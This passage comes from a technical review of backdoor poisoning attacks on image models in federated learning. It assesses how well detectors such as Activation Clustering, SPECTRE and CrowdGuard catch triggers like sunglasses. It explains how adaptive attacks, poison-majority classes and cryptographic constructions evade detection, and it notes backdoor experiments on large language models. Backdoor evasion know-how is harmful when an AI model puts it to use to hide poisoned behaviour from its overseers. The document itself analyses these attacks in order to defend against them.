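They tested four defences using the original developers' code: Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, STRIP and Neural Cleanse. STRIP blends a live input with other images and checks whether the prediction changes. Neural Cleanse searches a trained model for a small pattern that forces one prediction. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the activations of the network's last fully connected layer for clean and for poisoned images.

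| Object | Spectral Signatures: poison found | Activation Clustering: poison found | STRIP: triggered inputs found | Neural Cleanse: models flagged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 44% | 43% | 34% | 60% | 0.68 |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 41% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Tattoo, outline | 43% | 54% | 11% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44% | 48% | 21% | 0% | 0.74 |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 39% | 30% | 0.68 |
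| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 39% | 0% | 0.48 |

The figures are averages over ten models, each with a different target person. Activation Clustering's results varied widely between models, with standard deviations of 17 to 31 points, and it wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean images. When the researchers removed the images Spectral Signatures had found and retrained the models, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%.

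The SABLE experiments left open whether a backdoor trained on digitally edited photographs also works with real objects. Wenger and colleagues trained models on photographs with digitally inserted sunglasses or bandanas and tested them on people wearing the real object. The backdoors worked about as well as they did on edited test images.

The wrong objects sometimes triggered the backdoors, which could lead someone to discover them. More than half of 26 other accessories triggered the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever triggered the sunglasses backdoor, because three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. When the researchers retrained the model without those three people, all 15 pairs triggered the backdoor every time. Correctly labelled photographs of people in glasses can therefore make a backdoor more precise and harder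 to discover by accident.

### Was it the object or the amount of poison?

Wenger and colleagues argue that Activation Clustering fails because real objects may already be among the features of ordinary images, so the network processes poisoned and clean photographs similarly. As evidence, they cite the correlations, which range from 0.33 to 0.74 in the last fully connected layer and reach 0.86 in an earlier layer.

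The researchers' own figures give this explanation little support. If similarity to clean images hid the poison, the detectors should have found sunglasses, with a correlation of 0.33, much more easily than the filled-in tattoo, with 0.74. But Activation Clustering found 47% of the sunglasses poison and 48% of the tattoo poison, and Spectral Signatures found 41% and 44%. The researchers also give no correlation for a digital patch, so they have not shown that either correlation is unusually high.

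The amount of poison is a simpler explanation. If a share $p$ of the whole training set is poisoned and genuine examples of the target class make up a share $q$, the poisoned share of the target class is

$$\pi = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

Here $p$ is 25%, and the other 75% is spread over ten people, so $q$ is about 7.5% and $\pi$ is about 77%. The target person has roughly 43 genuine training photographs and 143 poisoned ones. Both detectors rely on poisoned examples being the minority. A detector that separated the two groups perfectly and then flagged the smaller one would flag every genuine photograph and none of the poisoned ones. Activation Clustering flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones, which is what would happen if it separated the groups only partially and flagged the smaller, mostly genuine one.

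The number of images removed may also have affected the results for Spectral Signatures. If the detector removed 1.5 × 25% = 37.5% of each class, it would have found 37.5% of the poison by chance and 49% at most. The reported figure was 41% to 45%. Removing 44% of the 143 poisoned photographs would leave about 80, alongside some 430 clean ones. Poison would then still make up about 16% of the training set, within the 15% to 25% that the researchers found sufficient for an attack, so it is unsurprising that retraining barely helped.

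A recent experiment with a plain white square as the trigger shows that both spectral signatures and activation clustering fail when enough of the training data is poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes makes up 10% of the images. The spectral result in the table is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

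| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success rate | Activation Clustering: poison found | Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

At 50%, Spectral Signatures is close to guessing, as the formula for the toy example predicts. Activation Clustering fails completely because Tamang's version ignores any group larger than 35% of its class. That rule prevents many false alarms on clean data, but it also stops the detector from flagging an evenly split class. On chest X-rays with two classes, clustering still found 99.5% of the poison when 10% of all images were poisoned. The target class there probably had many more genuine images for each poisoned one.

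So the 2020 results do not establish whether sunglasses evade either detector when they are a minority of the class. They might, since a real object could also be harder to separate. STRIP and Neural Cleanse do not examine the training set, so the amount of poison is a poor explanation for their failures. Wenger and colleagues suggest that STRIP fails because real objects fade when it blends two images, whereas bright digital patterns remain visible.

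A fair test would vary the trigger and the poisoned share of the target class separately, comparing sunglasses with a digital patch on the same faces at shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 77%. The ten-person dataset is too small for the lower shares, because at 10% a class with 43 genuine photographs would have only about five poisoned ones, but CelebA has enough portraits.

### Newer tests with unusual triggers

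Two more recent tests do little to settle the matter. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) used distortions from a radio amplifier as the trigger in a model that recognises types of radio signal. Activation Clustering produced a silhouette score of about 0.07, within the range that Chen and colleagues measured for clean classes. However, Salmi and Bogucka apparently clustered clean and triggered test signals together without first sorting them by label. With 11 signal types mixed together, two clusters would fit badly whether or not the trigger was detectable. Amplifier distortion is also very different from a semantic trigger such as a pair of sunglasses.

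By contrast, *3S-Attack* (2025) describes an attack with a trigger that is both "semantic" and invisible, and acknowledges that Activation Clustering can detect it. Because this trigger is not an everyday object, the result is little evidence about triggers such as sunglasses, but it does show that software can sometimes detect a trigger that people cannot see.

There is some reason to expect that clustering would find SABLE's portraits if they were a minority. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method works because poisoned examples still resemble the class they came from, and a hair-colour network has to learn the difference between grey and black hair. If so, the wrong labels would make the poisoned portraits detectable, and it would matter less that the sunglasses look natural. This reasoning is weaker for dark brown hair, which the network may barely distinguish from black, and it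 does not apply to poisoning with correct labels.

### Who could run these detectors

All four detectors need the labels and the training images, or at least the images' features, which in a federation only the client has.

An honest client whose photographs came from a contaminated source is in the best position to cluster activations. It wants to find the poisoned images, it has them, and they are probably a minority of its data. It can compute the features with the current global model, as long as that model has already learned to react to the trigger.

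In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), each client applies Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering to its own data and trains a small image generator on the examples these methods flag. The server averages the generators, uses the result to produce suspicious-looking images, and trains the finished model not to classify them confidently. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, this reduced the attack success rate to as little as 3.88%, with up to 40% of clients malicious. But the method assumes that malicious clients poison their data and otherwise follow the instructions. An attacker could instead train its generator on harmless images, and the server would have no direct way to tell.

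Attested hardware could force a client to run the detector on the images it trains on, but that would not help when most of a class is poisoned. The malicious client in the attribute-by-label table has 300 poisoned portraits and 210 genuine ones labelled "black hair", so that class is 59% poisoned, and a detector that looks for a minority would tend to flag the genuine portraits. The traffic-sign attack probably has the same effect, since few clients with 500 signs would have more than 100 genuine examples of the target sign.

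Pooling the data would restore the clean majority. If all eight clients in the face experiment shared their images, and 30% of the ordinary portraits showed black hair, 600 of about 2,820 "black hair" portraits would be poisoned, or 21%. But clients join a federation to avoid pooling their data. An investigator with a single seized device could instead add reference images. Adding 500 genuine portraits of black-haired people from elsewhere would lower the poisoned share from 59% to 30%. These portraits would have to resemble the client's own in lighting and camera quality, or the detector might separate the two sources instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones.

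The server can use a related method if clients send it summaries of their features. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022), each client averages the features of its examples with the suspect label and sends only that average. The server then runs SPECTRE on the averages to find unusual clients instead of unusual images. In the toy example, where clean points lie at 0 and poisoned ones at 3, a client whose class is 59% poisoned would send an average of 1.77. More poison therefore makes a client easier to find, as long as most of the other clients are honest. A client with 5% poison would send 0.15, which could easily fall within the normal variation between clients.

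Filtering clients in this way also has to keep working over many rounds. Wang, Hayase and colleagues trained a model on handwritten characters for 12,000 rounds with only 3% of clients malicious. The backdoor eventually succeeded almost every time under every existing defence they tried, including SPECTRE, MultiKrum and FLAME, because a little poison got through in each round and its effects accumulated. They add a second model that learns only from clients that pass the filter and stops training early, before it can learn the backdoor. When the main model predicts the suspect label, the second model gives the final answer. This reduced the attack success rate by 95% to 99% on that dataset.

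The server still has to trust the averages that clients report. Wang, Hayase and colleagues assume that malicious clients compute them correctly, and suggest trusted hardware as one way to enforce this. Without such enforcement, an attacker could train on poisoned portraits and report the average of only its clean ones.

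## When triggered and ordinary examples share the same features

The clustering detectors need a gap between the features of poisoned and genuine images. A gap usually appears, but a backdoor can work without one. To classify a grey-haired person in sunglasses as black-haired, a model only has to place the image's features on the "black hair" side of its decision boundary. Those features could lie among the features of people whose hair really is black.

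### Why a gap usually appears

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. One is that the trigger's signal dominates. The network has learned to treat grey hair as evidence against "black hair". To fit poisoned examples in which grey-haired people in sunglasses are labelled "black hair", it has to learn a signal for sunglasses that outweighs the hair. Most people who really have black hair lack that signal.

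The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, a separate rule that uses only the trigger. The rule "sunglasses mean black hair" is unrelated to telling hair colours apart, so the network is in effect learning two tasks and need not represent their examples alike.

In a toy network with two features, the first measures how dark the hair is and the second responds to sunglasses. Images of grey-haired people are centred at (0, 0) and images of black-haired people at (4, 0), and the network labels an image "black hair" whenever the two features add up to more than 2. An ordinary backdoor might place a grey-haired person in sunglasses at (0, 5). The hair still registers as grey, but the sunglasses feature alone brings the sum above 2. The squared distance to the centre of the black-haired group is 4² + 5² = 41, so the poisoned images lie far from the other images labelled "black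 hair".

### Attacks designed to close the gap

Qi and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that include correctly labelled images containing the trigger, much like the cover images that Tang and colleagues used. The training triggers are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later.

The researchers compared two such attacks with six ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. The table shows the share of poisoned images each detector removed, averaged over three runs. The silhouette scores are for the true split of the target class into poisoned and clean images.

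| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Picture blended in faintly | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 0.26 |
| Visible pattern that varies by image | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 0.44 |
| Invisible pattern that varies by image | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 0.39 |
| Trigger with correct labels | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 0.40 |
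| Patch that works on one source class | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Adaptive, blended picture | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive, patches | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in the ordinary attacks but almost none in the adaptive ones, which still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time after the model was retrained on the cleaned data. Latent separability is therefore common, but an attacker can avoid it.

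A gap between triggered and ordinary examples also does not guarantee detection. Activation Clustering found none of the invisible patterns, although their silhouette score was 0.39. When poison makes up only 3% of a class, k-means may well split the class along a larger natural difference instead. Averages close to one third probably mean the detector caught nearly everything in one of three runs and nothing in the other two.

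The triggers were all synthetic, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker could do the same with an everyday object. The attacks also stayed hidden only while there was little poison. The detectors began to find them again when the researchers raised the number of mislabelled images to 1,000, roughly a sixth of the target class. The sunglasses federation exceeds that share, since poison would make up 21% of the "black hair" images even if all the clients pooled their data.

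Hiding the poison also weakens the attack. With no correctly labelled trigger images, the blended attack succeeded 89.0% of the time and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. Adding 450 such images kept SPECTRE from removing any poison but lowered the success rate to 56.5%. The attacker can partly offset this drop by using a stronger trigger after training than during it. When Qi and colleagues eliminated both this difference in strength and the variety of triggers, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the poison.

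This trade-off matters for common objects such as sunglasses. Honest clients' own photographs of people in sunglasses would affect the global model much as the attacker's correctly labelled images do. They would weaken the backdoor, but they could also make the remaining poisoned images harder to separate from ordinary ones. Nobody has measured either effect for sunglasses.

#### Other data and networks

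The results outside the main experiment are less consistent. On GTSRB, SPECTRE missed both adaptive attacks, but it also missed three of the four ordinary ones, so this is weak evidence that the adaptive design works. The clearest support comes from a test on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, at the same 224-pixel width as the SABLE images. In that test, SPECTRE removed all the ordinary poison and none of the adaptive poison, while Activation Clustering and SCAn removed nothing in either case.

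How well a detector works also depends on the network. When Qi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on VGG-16, Spectral Signatures removed 59.3% and 53.3% of the poisoned examples in the two adaptive attacks. The other three detectors removed none, including SPECTRE, which had been the best in the main experiment.

Even for the adaptive attacks, Qi and colleagues could use the true list of poisoned images to draw a boundary in feature space that partly separated those images from the clean ones. A better detector might find that difference without the list. They left open whether an attacker who controls only training data can remove the difference completely.

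Some earlier attacks made triggered and ordinary examples share the same features by controlling the training itself. A malicious client in a federation has only partial control over training. It can train its own copy of the model with any objective, including one that hides the poison, but it cannot control how honest clients train or how averaging changes its update.

### SABLE pushes each triggered image away from its twin

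One of SABLE's training aims seems at first to help the defender, because it deliberately separates features. For an ordinary photograph $x^c$ and its edited version $x^t$, with features $\phi(x^c)$ and $\phi(x^t)$, Herath and colleagues add a penalty to the malicious client's training loss:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\!\big(0,\; \delta - \lVert \phi(x^c) - \phi(x^t) \rVert^2\big)$$

The penalty applies only while the squared distance between the triggered and unedited versions of an image is smaller than a chosen margin $\delta$. It therefore pushes the triggered version away from the unedited one, but not away from the class given by the triggered version's label.

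The toy network makes the difference concrete. Suppose that $\delta$ is 10, that the unedited twin lies at the centre of the grey-haired group, (0, 0), and that the triggered image lies at (3.5, 0.5). The squared distances are

$$\text{to the twin and its class: } 3.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 12.5 \qquad \text{to the black-haired centre: } 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$$

The penalty is zero, and the network classifies the image as "black" because the features add up to 4. A detector that groups images by assigned label compares this image with those of black-haired people and may not flag it. If genuine images have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the poisoned images lie 0.7 standard deviations from the centre. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved for Spectral Signatures requires a distance of about 4.5 standard deviations when 30% of the class is poisoned.

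But the formula does not force this outcome. A triggered image at (0, 5), the conspicuous position from before, has a squared distance of 25 from its twin, so it also avoids the penalty, and the network also classifies it as "black". Nothing in the separation term draws a triggered image towards the black-haired group, but Herath and colleagues credit the term with aligning the two. One possible reason for the alignment is that SABLE is also designed to keep the parameters close to those of the global model. Reusing the features that already indicate black hair may require a smaller change than building a strong new signal for sunglasses.

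Herath and colleagues varied the penalty's weight on the face task under Trimmed Mean. The attack success rate rose as the weight increased from very small to moderate, then fell when it became too large, while clean accuracy stayed fairly steady. This is evidence that the penalty helps the attack work, but not that it hides the poison from a clustering detector.

The penalty may be detectable in the near-identical pairs that a malicious client keeps, because the two photographs in each pair end up with very different features. A program could look for these differences by comparing near-duplicates instead of images with the same label.

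### What the published feature plots show

Herath and colleagues used UMAP to plot features from a ResNet-18 hair-colour model trained under MultiKrum. UMAP reduces hundreds of dimensions to two while trying to keep similar points together. With SABLE, many triggered images overlap the target class or cluster tightly with it. Triggered images are more scattered under the simple attack, which lacks the separation term, and move only part of the way toward the target class.

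The researchers call this qualitative evidence, and it is hard to draw stronger conclusions from it. UMAP can distort distances, so two groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the original 512 dimensions. A detector could also use a tight cluster inside the black-haired region to identify the triggered examples. Neither this paper nor the later colour study by Herath and colleagues gives a silhouette score.

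The difference between the two plots may also reflect how often each attack succeeds. Under MultiKrum, SABLE succeeded far more often than the simple attack on this network. An image that the model still classifies as grey-haired must lie outside the black-haired region, so the less successful attack's images would look more scattered even if neither attack hid its triggered images among ordinary ones. A fairer comparison would include only triggered images that the model misclassifies and measure how far they lie from genuine images of the target class.

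#### An attack that aligns features directly

*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a federated attack that makes triggered images resemble the target class in feature space. The experiments used 100 clients, with a single attacker taking part about ten times. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time against each of six defences. Two of these, MultiKrum and FLAME, reduced a conventional backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 1%.

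The feature plots are again less clear than the success rates. In one, triggered images still form a separate cluster, but it lies beside the target class. The researchers describe another plot as showing triggered images well inside the target class. None of the six defences clusters the features of training images, so the experiments don't show whether Activation Clustering or SPECTRE would find a cluster so close to the target class.

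SPA's triggers are also computed noise patterns, which the attacker adjusts to the current global model. With fixed triggers and no defence, attack success rates ranged from 54% to 90%. Sunglasses are closer to a fixed trigger, since an attacker can choose their colour or shape but cannot redesign them pixel by pixel. The 98% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what feature alignment would achieve with an everyday object.

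### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

The experiments show particular detectors failing against particular attacks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this claim with examples rather than a formal theorem.

In one example, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to an image of something else then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". A dataset in which many cats wear hats is unusual, but all its labels are correct. In another example, nobody tampered with the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 model predict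 "deer". A detector that flags every object with this kind of influence would flag much of what a model has legitimately learned.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Clustering relies on poisoned and clean examples being separable in the model's latent space. Methods that search for a trigger often assume that it is small, but a hat is a large trigger. Other defences assume that poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones, which can be false when the poisoned labels are correct.

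The argument is strongest when the triggered examples are correctly labeled. Spotting SABLE's false labels requires only knowing what grey hair looks like, which is also an assumption about the data, but a fairly safe one. The argument therefore rules out a universal detector that uses only the dataset, but not checks that use outside knowledge, as label checks do.

#### Detection when the trigger is the strongest feature

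Khaddaj and colleagues then prove that detection is possible under an assumption of their own. They define a feature as anything an image either has or lacks, such as sunglasses. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin by which models prefer the given label of an image with that feature, after training on exactly $k$ other images that have it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

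Suppose models trained with 100 mislabelled sunglasses portraits give "black hair" a margin of 1.50 on another such portrait, and models trained with 101 give it a margin of 1.52. The strength at 100 is then 0.02.

The proof needs two conditions. The trigger must be stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of images, by at least some amount $\Delta$. And a simple linear formula must predict a model's output from the list of images in its training set, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. If $n$ is the number of training images, $p$ the number with the trigger and $C$ a constant, then whenever

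$$\Delta > 2\,p\,C\,\varepsilon^{1/2}\,n^{1/4}$$

one particular search over all sets of $p$ images has a single best answer, the set of images with the trigger. That search is too slow to carry out exactly, so the working method uses an approximation that the proof does not cover.

It still performed well on eight attacks with artificial triggers on CIFAR-10. After the researchers removed the most suspicious images and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

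Activation Clustering and SPECTRE did badly in the same tests. In one attack with 1.5% poison and wrong labels, the model classified 19.9% of triggered images correctly without a defence, 19.7% after Activation Clustering and 20.2% after SPECTRE. Qi and colleagues had found that SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in six ordinary attacks, also on CIFAR-10. The two teams used different networks and amounts of poison, but neither paper explains the conflict. The conflict suggests that clustering is fragile even against attackers who don't try to evade it.

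The strongest-feature condition failed in one of the eight cases. In that case, 5% of the training images were poisoned, and the model had learned the trigger so thoroughly that another poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller random samples, with fewer poisoned images in each, fixed the problem. In the sunglasses federation, 30% of a malicious client's images are poisoned, so the condition would probably fail there for the same reason.

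The method requires the training images, which only the client has, and a lot of retraining. The researchers trained 100,000 models for each experiment. These requirements are less of an obstacle for an investigator who has seized one client's device. On the fastest hardware that Herath and colleagues tested, an honest client took 0.58 seconds for one pass of ResNet-18 over 1,000 portraits. At that speed, training 100,000 models with 20 passes each over 500 portraits would take just under a week. Sunglasses could plausibly be the strongest feature in the collection, because 300 portraits contradict everything else the model learns about hair, but this remains an open question.

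### Backdoors protected by cryptography

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, though under conditions that fit federated learning poorly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to build them.

The first uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker modifies a finished model to check each input for a hidden signature and give the wrong answer if it finds a valid one. A defender who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The proof assumes that forging is infeasible, that the attacker can alter the model directly, and that the defender cannot look inside it.

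The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who can read every parameter. It applies to a simple type of model that computes random features of its input and learns only how to combine them. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used to choose those features, and the backdoor stays hidden even if the defender can verify that training otherwise followed the prescribed steps. This proof also depends on a cryptographic problem being hard to solve, and does not cover deep networks such as ResNet-18.

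A client in a federation normally cannot write the final parameters or choose the randomness for everyone's training, and each round of averaging would disturb a carefully constructed signature check. The exception is a client that multiplies its update enough to replace the global model, as in the 2018 attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. If it did so in the last round, no honest training would follow to damage the result. A dishonest server, or a company that trains a model alone, fits the assumptions much better.

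Everyday triggers don't fit these constructions. In both, the attacker needs a secret key to compute the slight change to each input that activates the backdoor. Wearing sunglasses takes no key, so a defender who happens to test the model on grey-haired people in sunglasses will see the backdoor work. Such a backdoor therefore cannot be undetectable in the sense of these proofs.

#### Random triggers and obfuscated models

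Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In their formal game, the attacker picks a backdoored function from a known class, and the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing time is unlimited, defending a class is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. If time is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning for some classes, but impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how.

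Only the condition that the trigger is random clearly fails for sunglasses, because an attacker in a federation chooses the object, and the colour experiments show that a well-chosen one works better. The positive results therefore don't carry over, since they protect only against attackers who can't choose the trigger. The impossibility result doesn't have this problem, because an attacker who can win with a random trigger can also win with a chosen one.

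The attacker in the game specifies the whole function, whereas a malicious client makes only small changes to a shared model through training. Large neural networks can in principle contain an obfuscated program, but there is no known way for one client in eight, or one in a million, to insert one by sending updates that the server averages with everyone else's.

### What a backdoor learned from labels gives away

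Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that how a backdoor is installed limits how well it can hide. If information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training data, then the training procedure has learned to tell triggered inputs from others using labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain the same kind of rule.

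The copy is as accurate as the original backdoor. If the backdoor misses at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and wrongly fires on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the rest, then

$$\Pr[\text{the reconstructed rule is wrong}] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

If a backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 3% of the others, the defender can tell the two groups apart by whether it fires, and will be wrong at most 5% of the time. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, an attacker cannot install it by poisoning labels.

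Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule depended on a single number in a sequence of 16. The attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction of it was 85% to 93% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, but on new sequences neither they nor the defender did better than guessing.

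SABLE nearly meets the condition about labels. Its client uses an unusual training loss, but the client's only information about the trigger is in its labelled images and their unedited versions, and a defender with similar pairs could train in the same way. The result does not cover the correctly labelled photographs with altered pixels in the study by Dao and colleagues, because the attacker computes the alterations from the trigger. It also does not cover a client that writes a backdoor directly into the parameters.

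The proof also assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has representative examples with and without the trigger. It concerns reconstructing a known backdoor rather than noticing an unknown one. If the trigger is sunglasses, a person could probably guess the rule from a handful of examples, but getting those examples is difficult when nobody knows which object to photograph.

In one experiment, Kaneko's defender also had to find the examples. The trigger was a set of words or strings that all had to appear in a text, and an existing search method proposed likely triggers using only the backdoored model. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when it received correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed. Wearing sunglasses is a simple trigger rule, but sunglasses have no fixed set of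 pixels that a search could recover as it would a string.

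## Comparing the hidden representations of clients' models

The server has no training images to cluster, but it can run a probe set through the model each client returns, unless secure aggregation hides the individual models. A model that represents the probes differently from the rest may have learned something the others have not.

Detectors built on this idea follow the same steps:

1. Choose a probe set.
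2. Run it through every client's model, and usually through the current global model as well, and record the features.
3. Turn the differences into a score for each client.
4. Reject the clients with unusual scores, or give them less weight in the average.

FLARE, a 2022 defence, is a simple example. According to *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024), the server keeps its own dataset, records features from one layer of each model and compares each model with its nearest neighbours. Suppose five models produce the feature values 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 5.0 for the same input, and the server lists the two nearest neighbours of each. The model at 3.2 appears on four lists and the model at 5.0 on none, so the model at 5.0 is the most suspicious.

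Rieger and colleagues object that servers rarely have suitable data for FLARE, and that an attacker who knows which layer the server inspects can keep that layer normal and put the backdoor in another. They did not test FLARE.

### FeRA: models that change too little

A later system needs very little server data. FeRA, which Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, propose, uses 64 probe images and reads the features just before the final layer. Let $H_i$ be a table of client $i$'s features with one row per probe, and $H_{\text{global}}$ the same table for the current global model. FeRA computes

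$$\Delta_i = H_i - H_{\text{global}}, \qquad \sigma_i = \lambda_{\max}\big(\mathrm{cov}(\Delta_i)\big), \qquad \delta_i = \lVert \Delta_i \rVert_F$$

$\Delta_i$ records how far local training moved each probe in feature space. $\sigma_i$ is the variance of those movements along the direction in which they vary most, and $\delta_i$ is the overall size of the movements. FeRA rescales both numbers using the median and spread across clients, then combines them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

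Unusually, a low score is suspicious. Obioma and colleagues reason that honest clients' varied data move the features in many directions, while a backdoor keeps moving them towards one trigger. In their experiments, the five largest variances were on average 68% lower for malicious clients than for honest ones.

FeRA flags a client that meets three conditions: its variance score is in the lower half, its parameters' alignment with the global model is in the lower half, and its similarity to its closest fellow client is in the top 30% or 40%. A separate rule flags clients whose $\sigma_i$ is far above the median, to catch attackers who scale up their updates. FeRA multiplies a flagged client's update by 0.1 instead of rejecting it, so a false alarm does less harm.

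Because the three conditions rank clients against each other, some honest clients can meet them even when nobody is attacking. If the rankings were independent, FeRA would flag 7.5% to 10% of clients in every round. The measured false alarm rates are higher. In three runs at the default settings, with 10% of clients malicious, FeRA flagged 94% of malicious updates and 16%, 26% and 36% of honest ones. At the 26% rate, it flags about 2.5 honest clients for every malicious one.

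Researchers often simulate uneven data with a parameter $\alpha$, where smaller values concentrate each client's images in fewer classes. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate under FeRA was 1.9% at $\alpha = 0.2$ but 7.6% at $\alpha = 0.1$, where three of the attacks succeeded 13% to 19% of the time. The triggers were patches, blended patterns, computed noise and edge-case images, not everyday objects or attributes.

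### Reading the outputs instead of the features

DeepSight, also from 2022, compares the scores that each client's model and the global model give to randomly generated inputs. It also measures how much training changed the parameters that feed each output class. Both measurements partly reflect the mix of labels a client trained on. DeepSight assumes that an attacker's data are less varied than an honest client's. It groups the clients by these measurements and rejects groups with too few apparently honest members. It also scales down updates that are too large.

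*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) tested DeepSight on the 2018 attack's semantic trigger, cars in front of vertically striped walls. The federation had 100 clients with very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.2$), and for 250 rounds, one of the ten clients in each round was malicious. Over 12 combinations of attack method and starting round, DeepSight flagged honest updates slightly more often than malicious ones, at an average of 6.3% compared with 4.8%.

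DeepSight also never caught more than 9.6% of malicious updates when the trigger was a pixel pattern, so the natural trigger does not explain its low detection rate. The semantic backdoor's average success rate still fell from 57% to 41% under DeepSight, perhaps because DeepSight shortens updates. A later comparison by Obioma and colleagues also found partial protection, with the Neurotoxin attack succeeding 39% to 48% of the time under DeepSight and at least 90% of the time without a defence.

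BackdoorIndicator, the method that Li and Dai propose, plants something harmless in the global model and checks whether it survives local training:

1. Before each round, the server trains the global model on 800 images unrelated to the task, each with a randomly chosen label from the task.
2. The clients train as usual. Honest training gradually erases these arbitrary labels. Training a backdoor tends to preserve those that match its target class, because in both cases the model is learning to give a label to images unlike the ordinary members of that class.
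3. The server tests each returned model on the 800 images and rejects it if accuracy for any one label exceeds 95%.

On the striped-wall trigger, BackdoorIndicator caught an average of 71% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 24% of honest ones. The backdoor never worked in seven of the 12 tests, and it succeeded at most 28% of the time in the others. BackdoorIndicator did worst against Chameleon, an attack that adjusts how close backdoor images lie to others in feature space. In one test it caught only 17% of Chameleon's updates and wrongly flagged 25% of honest ones.

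The server doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method relies on triggered images being unusual for the target class. A photo of a grey-haired person in sunglasses is ordinary for a hair-colour model but unusual for the class "black hair", so the method might work on SABLE. It might work less well if SABLE does move the features of triggered images in among those of black-haired people.

### CrowdGuard: honest clients as inspectors

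CrowdGuard, the system of Rieger and colleagues, uses the clients' own images as probes. Each client has a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the kind of protected hardware that could also run attested label checks. The server sends every client's model to every enclave, where it meets that client's images but the client cannot read it. Each enclave then does the following:

1. It runs the images through the global model and all the clients' models and records the output of every layer.
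2. For image $x$, model $m$ and layer $l$, it measures the distance $d_{m,l}(x)$ between the layer's output in model $m$ and in the global model. It does this twice, once with ordinary distance and once with the angle between the outputs.
3. It divides by the distance for the inspecting client's own model, $j$, and exaggerates the result:

$$r = \frac{d_{m,l}(x)}{d_{j,l}(x)}, \qquad \text{score} = \mathrm{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2$$

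4. It averages the scores within each class, keeps layers and classes separate, and then compresses them into one number per model.
5. It tests whether the numbers above the median are distributed like those below it, and looks for outliers. If anything is significant, it splits the models into two groups, votes against the smaller one and repeats the tests on the rest.

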